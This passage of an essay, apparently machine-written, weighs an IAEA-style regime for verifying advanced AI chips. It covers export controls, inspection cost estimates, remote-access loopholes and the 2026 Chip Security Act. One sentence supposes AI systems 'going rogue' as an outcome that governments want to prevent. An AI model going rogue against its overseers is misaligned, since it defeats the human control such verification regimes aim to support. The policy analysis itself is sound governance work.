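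Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* lists three differences between AI and nuclear technology: nobody has established how AI could destroy the world, private companies dominate AI, and AI is intangible, which makes it hard to safeguard the way nuclear material is. The second point seems the weakest, since companies also run many nuclear plants, and their governments answer for them to the IAEA. The third is right about AI models, which anyone with access can copy, but it doesn't apply to chips. However, accounting for chips would not reveal a stolen copy of a model.

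Wasil notes that governments had to agree on the nuclear threat before they could create the IAEA, and that the bombs dropped on Japan had made the threat obvious. Experts still dispute whether, when and how AI might cause a comparable disaster. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object to the nuclear comparison as a whole. They see AI as a general-purpose technology that governments should regulate sector by sector.

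Baker partly agrees, writing that states probably care less about AI security than about nuclear weapons and so would be less willing to accept costly verification, though that could change. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more hopeful. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that almost everyone objects to some outcomes, such as AI systems going rogue or making biological weapons easy to build, and that governments could agree on minimum standards to guard against them.

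Horowitz and Kahn's objection is stronger against a general AI regulator than against a chip count. Uranium also has many uses, and safeguards leave a state free to generate electricity with it. But the NPT forbids one well-defined thing, and governments have not agreed on an equivalent for chips. Export controls don't need such an agreement, because a single government can decide that it doesn't want its chips in a certain country, but a treaty between the United States and China would need a danger that worries both.

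### What the holder gets

Chips are the obvious thing to offer in return for inspection. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most capable AI. This requirement closely resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition.

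American export controls already include a cruder version of safeguards inspections. The Commerce Department's export control agency, BIS, sends officials abroad to check that buyers are using controlled goods as they said they would, but these officials need the host government's cooperation. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, BIS can restrict a buyer's supplies if the buyer's government blocks a check. If the government still blocks the check after 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a list that makes further purchases harder. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to a list that requires a licence for almost everything.

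This kind of pressure depends on the buyer having no other supplier. Brundage thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear technology because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. By comparison, nine states have nuclear weapons. But the better Chinese AI chips become, the less a country gives up by refusing American terms.

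The holder must also trust the supplier to keep its promises. Iran accepted extra inspections under the 2015 nuclear deal in return for sanctions relief, but the United States later left the deal and reimposed its sanctions. Wasil concludes that such agreements depend on the changing interests of powerful states. This matters less for an agreement meant to be temporary, and Wasil suggests that one on advanced AI might need to last only 10, 30 or 50 years, while researchers learn to build such systems safely.

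### What a data centre would have to reveal

A government might consider the locations of its data centres secret. Baker replies that nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they based their nuclear weapons.

Checking a chip's identity should expose very little else. An inspector can read a label, switch the chip on and request a signed reply without seeing a customer's data or the model the chip is running. Companies may still worry about having an inspector or an unfamiliar device near their servers. Baker points out that states accepted a similar risk at nuclear plants.

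Checking what a chip has computed is much harder to do discreetly, because the evidence is itself confidential. Inspectors at Resende could measure the uranium without seeing the centrifuges, but a verifier checking whether a company has trained a forbidden model needs some information about that model. Baker therefore makes the optimistic conclusion conditional on further research into private and secure inspection methods.

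### What the inspections would cost

Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspections (funding for the inspectorate and interruptions at the sites) would be no higher than those states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. The estimate assumes that the rules cover only AI development that uses a lot of computing power in data centres, and that nobody can avoid them by using ordinary consumer chips. It leaves out the cost of designing and manufacturing chips with verification features, and any computing power those features use. Baker thinks research could reduce these costs enough to keep the total similar to that of nuclear non-proliferation.

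The estimate dates from 2023, and the world has many more chips now. A rough update can start from the IAEA's regular budget for verification, which has been about €160 million a year in the mid-2020s. Divided among the 280 inspectors the agency had in 2021, that is about €570,000 each, including a share of the laboratories, cameras and office staff. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumed, one annual round of random checks on the estimated 20.2 million AI chips would cost:

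| Missing chips the verifier wants a 95% chance of detecting | Random checks | Inspectors | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 6 | €3.4 million |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 60 | €34 million |
| 100 | 600,000 | 600 | €340 million |
| 16 | 3.4 million | 3,400 | €1.9 billion |

Checking for a loss of about 216 chips would cost as much as the IAEA's whole verification budget. With a round of checks every three months, the same budget would cover checking for a loss of about 860. Baker's conclusion therefore still looks right if the aim is to detect the loss of 1,000 chips or more, but wrong if governments want to detect the loss of a few dozen. These figures assume a complete list of the world's chips, which does not exist.

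Even the highest figure, €1.9 billion, is less than half of one per cent of the value of the equipment, since 20.2 million chips would be worth about $500 billion at an illustrative $25,000 each. Checks that could detect a loss of 1,000 chips would cost about €1.70 per chip per year. Cost seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, although a company that has to stop a training run for an inspection may lose far more than the inspector's salary.

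The industry mostly objects to features in the chips. According to a June 2026 news report, *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine trust in American chips. The companies that signed a letter in favour of the bill include GeoComply, which sells location checks, and both sides have a commercial interest in their positions.

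### Where a chip is and what it does

Inspectors can largely tell whether plutonium is being misused by checking where it is, because 2 kg in a sealed can in its declared store isn't in a bomb. Location is weaker evidence for chips, which can do forbidden work without leaving their declared racks.

A rule about where chips are located can't prevent companies from using them remotely, so governments need a separate rule about access. For example, a company in Shenzhen could rent 1,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur over the internet and finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 116 days at full speed, and every chip would pass every location check. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) cite Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who said the legislation would require licences for remote access to AI chips. A licence application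 is a declaration about how the chips will be used, which a signed reply about their location couldn't verify.

Brundage calls the general difficulty the "last mile problem". It may be feasible to track the ten largest data centres, but much harder to track the largest thousand, or to notice that a company has disabled a safety feature that was slowing its research. Similarly, inspectors can measure Iran's uranium enrichment far more easily than they can establish whether its government has decided to build a weapon.

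The 2015 deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that, if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would still need about a year to get enough material for one. Brundage warns that the equivalent interval for AI could conceivably be hours or minutes, though the most dangerous activities might take months. Brundage hopes that AI systems could act as trusted auditors, but says that nobody yet knows which risks this would work for.

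Export controls restrict where chips may go, so a chip's location is most of what a regulator needs to know to check compliance. For rules about how chips are used, the regulator can use the location to determine which building to visit and which country's courts have power over the operator.

### The law in December 2026

In December 2026, Congress was close to passing a requirement to verify the location of exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) reports that the text included the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would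 block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The defence bill was not yet law on 9 December, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, contains a detailed version of the act from June 2026, though the December wording may differ. The June version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data centre chips sent abroad. The department could choose among periodic audits at the buyer's site, timed pings from a trusted landmark server, and periodic attestations by a company that all the chips are accounted for. It could also approve other methods that worked well enough.

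In this bill, "attestation" means a statement by a company, usually an American one that operates the chips itself, rather than a signed reply from a chip. Such a statement is a declaration, so if the department accepted it without other evidence, the law would require no independent measurement. A House Rules Committee (2025) text from the previous August had required a mechanism "that permits location verification" for every covered chip.

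| Duty or power | Status on 9 December 2026 | What it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Licence holders document downstream users of certain chips sold to China | In force | Declaration |
| American officials check goods at the buyer's site | In use | Measurement |
| Exporters need a permit to move American AI chips out of or through Malaysia | Announced in July 2025 | Declaration |
| Company attests that all its chips are accounted for | Option in the Chip Security Act | Declaration |
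| Periodic audit at the buyer's site | Option in the Chip Security Act | Measurement, if the auditor is independent of the owner |
| Timed pings from a landmark server | Option in the Chip Security Act | Measurement |
| Commerce Department keeps a record of each chip's location and user | Optional power in the Chip Security Act | Declaration, where companies supply the entries |
| Companies report chips that fail a check | Possible rule under the Chip Security Act | Declaration about a measurement |
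| Licence for remote access to chips | Proposed in the defence bill | Declaration |

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, makes two good criticisms of the version the committee passed in March. That version calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest owner could bring chips back in time for the auditor. It also makes the record of locations and users optional. The June version is weaker in another respect. It says the final rule "may" require companies to report chips that failed a check, whereas the March version said the rule must require this.

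The June text also bars the department from using the act to require a remote off switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. The department could waive the requirements if they put American chips at too great a disadvantage to foreign ones. Belfield's agreement would face the same limit on bargaining power. The department would also have to consider recommending looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which would give buyers something in return for being checked.

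The checks would not apply to chips inside the United States. In one way this is more unequal than the NPT, under which the nuclear-weapon states opened some civilian plants to international inspectors. A foreign buyer would consent to the checks by buying the chip, but its government would not have agreed to them. Strict data laws in some countries are part of this problem, and the June text would require the department to explain how the rules would work there. China had objected to all three chip bills by July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

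In Baker's history of arms control, the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, which is a reason not to dismiss a weak and one-sided law. Inspectors began with research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends building a limited system for chips early, with legal powers that governments can extend quickly. For exported chips, the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department demand the kind of inventory report that Krawec proposed. The department could compare a declaration with a measurement for each chip if it used that power and also required pings. Accepting company attestations without keeping a record would leave it with no list of chips and no independent way to test what the companies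 told it.
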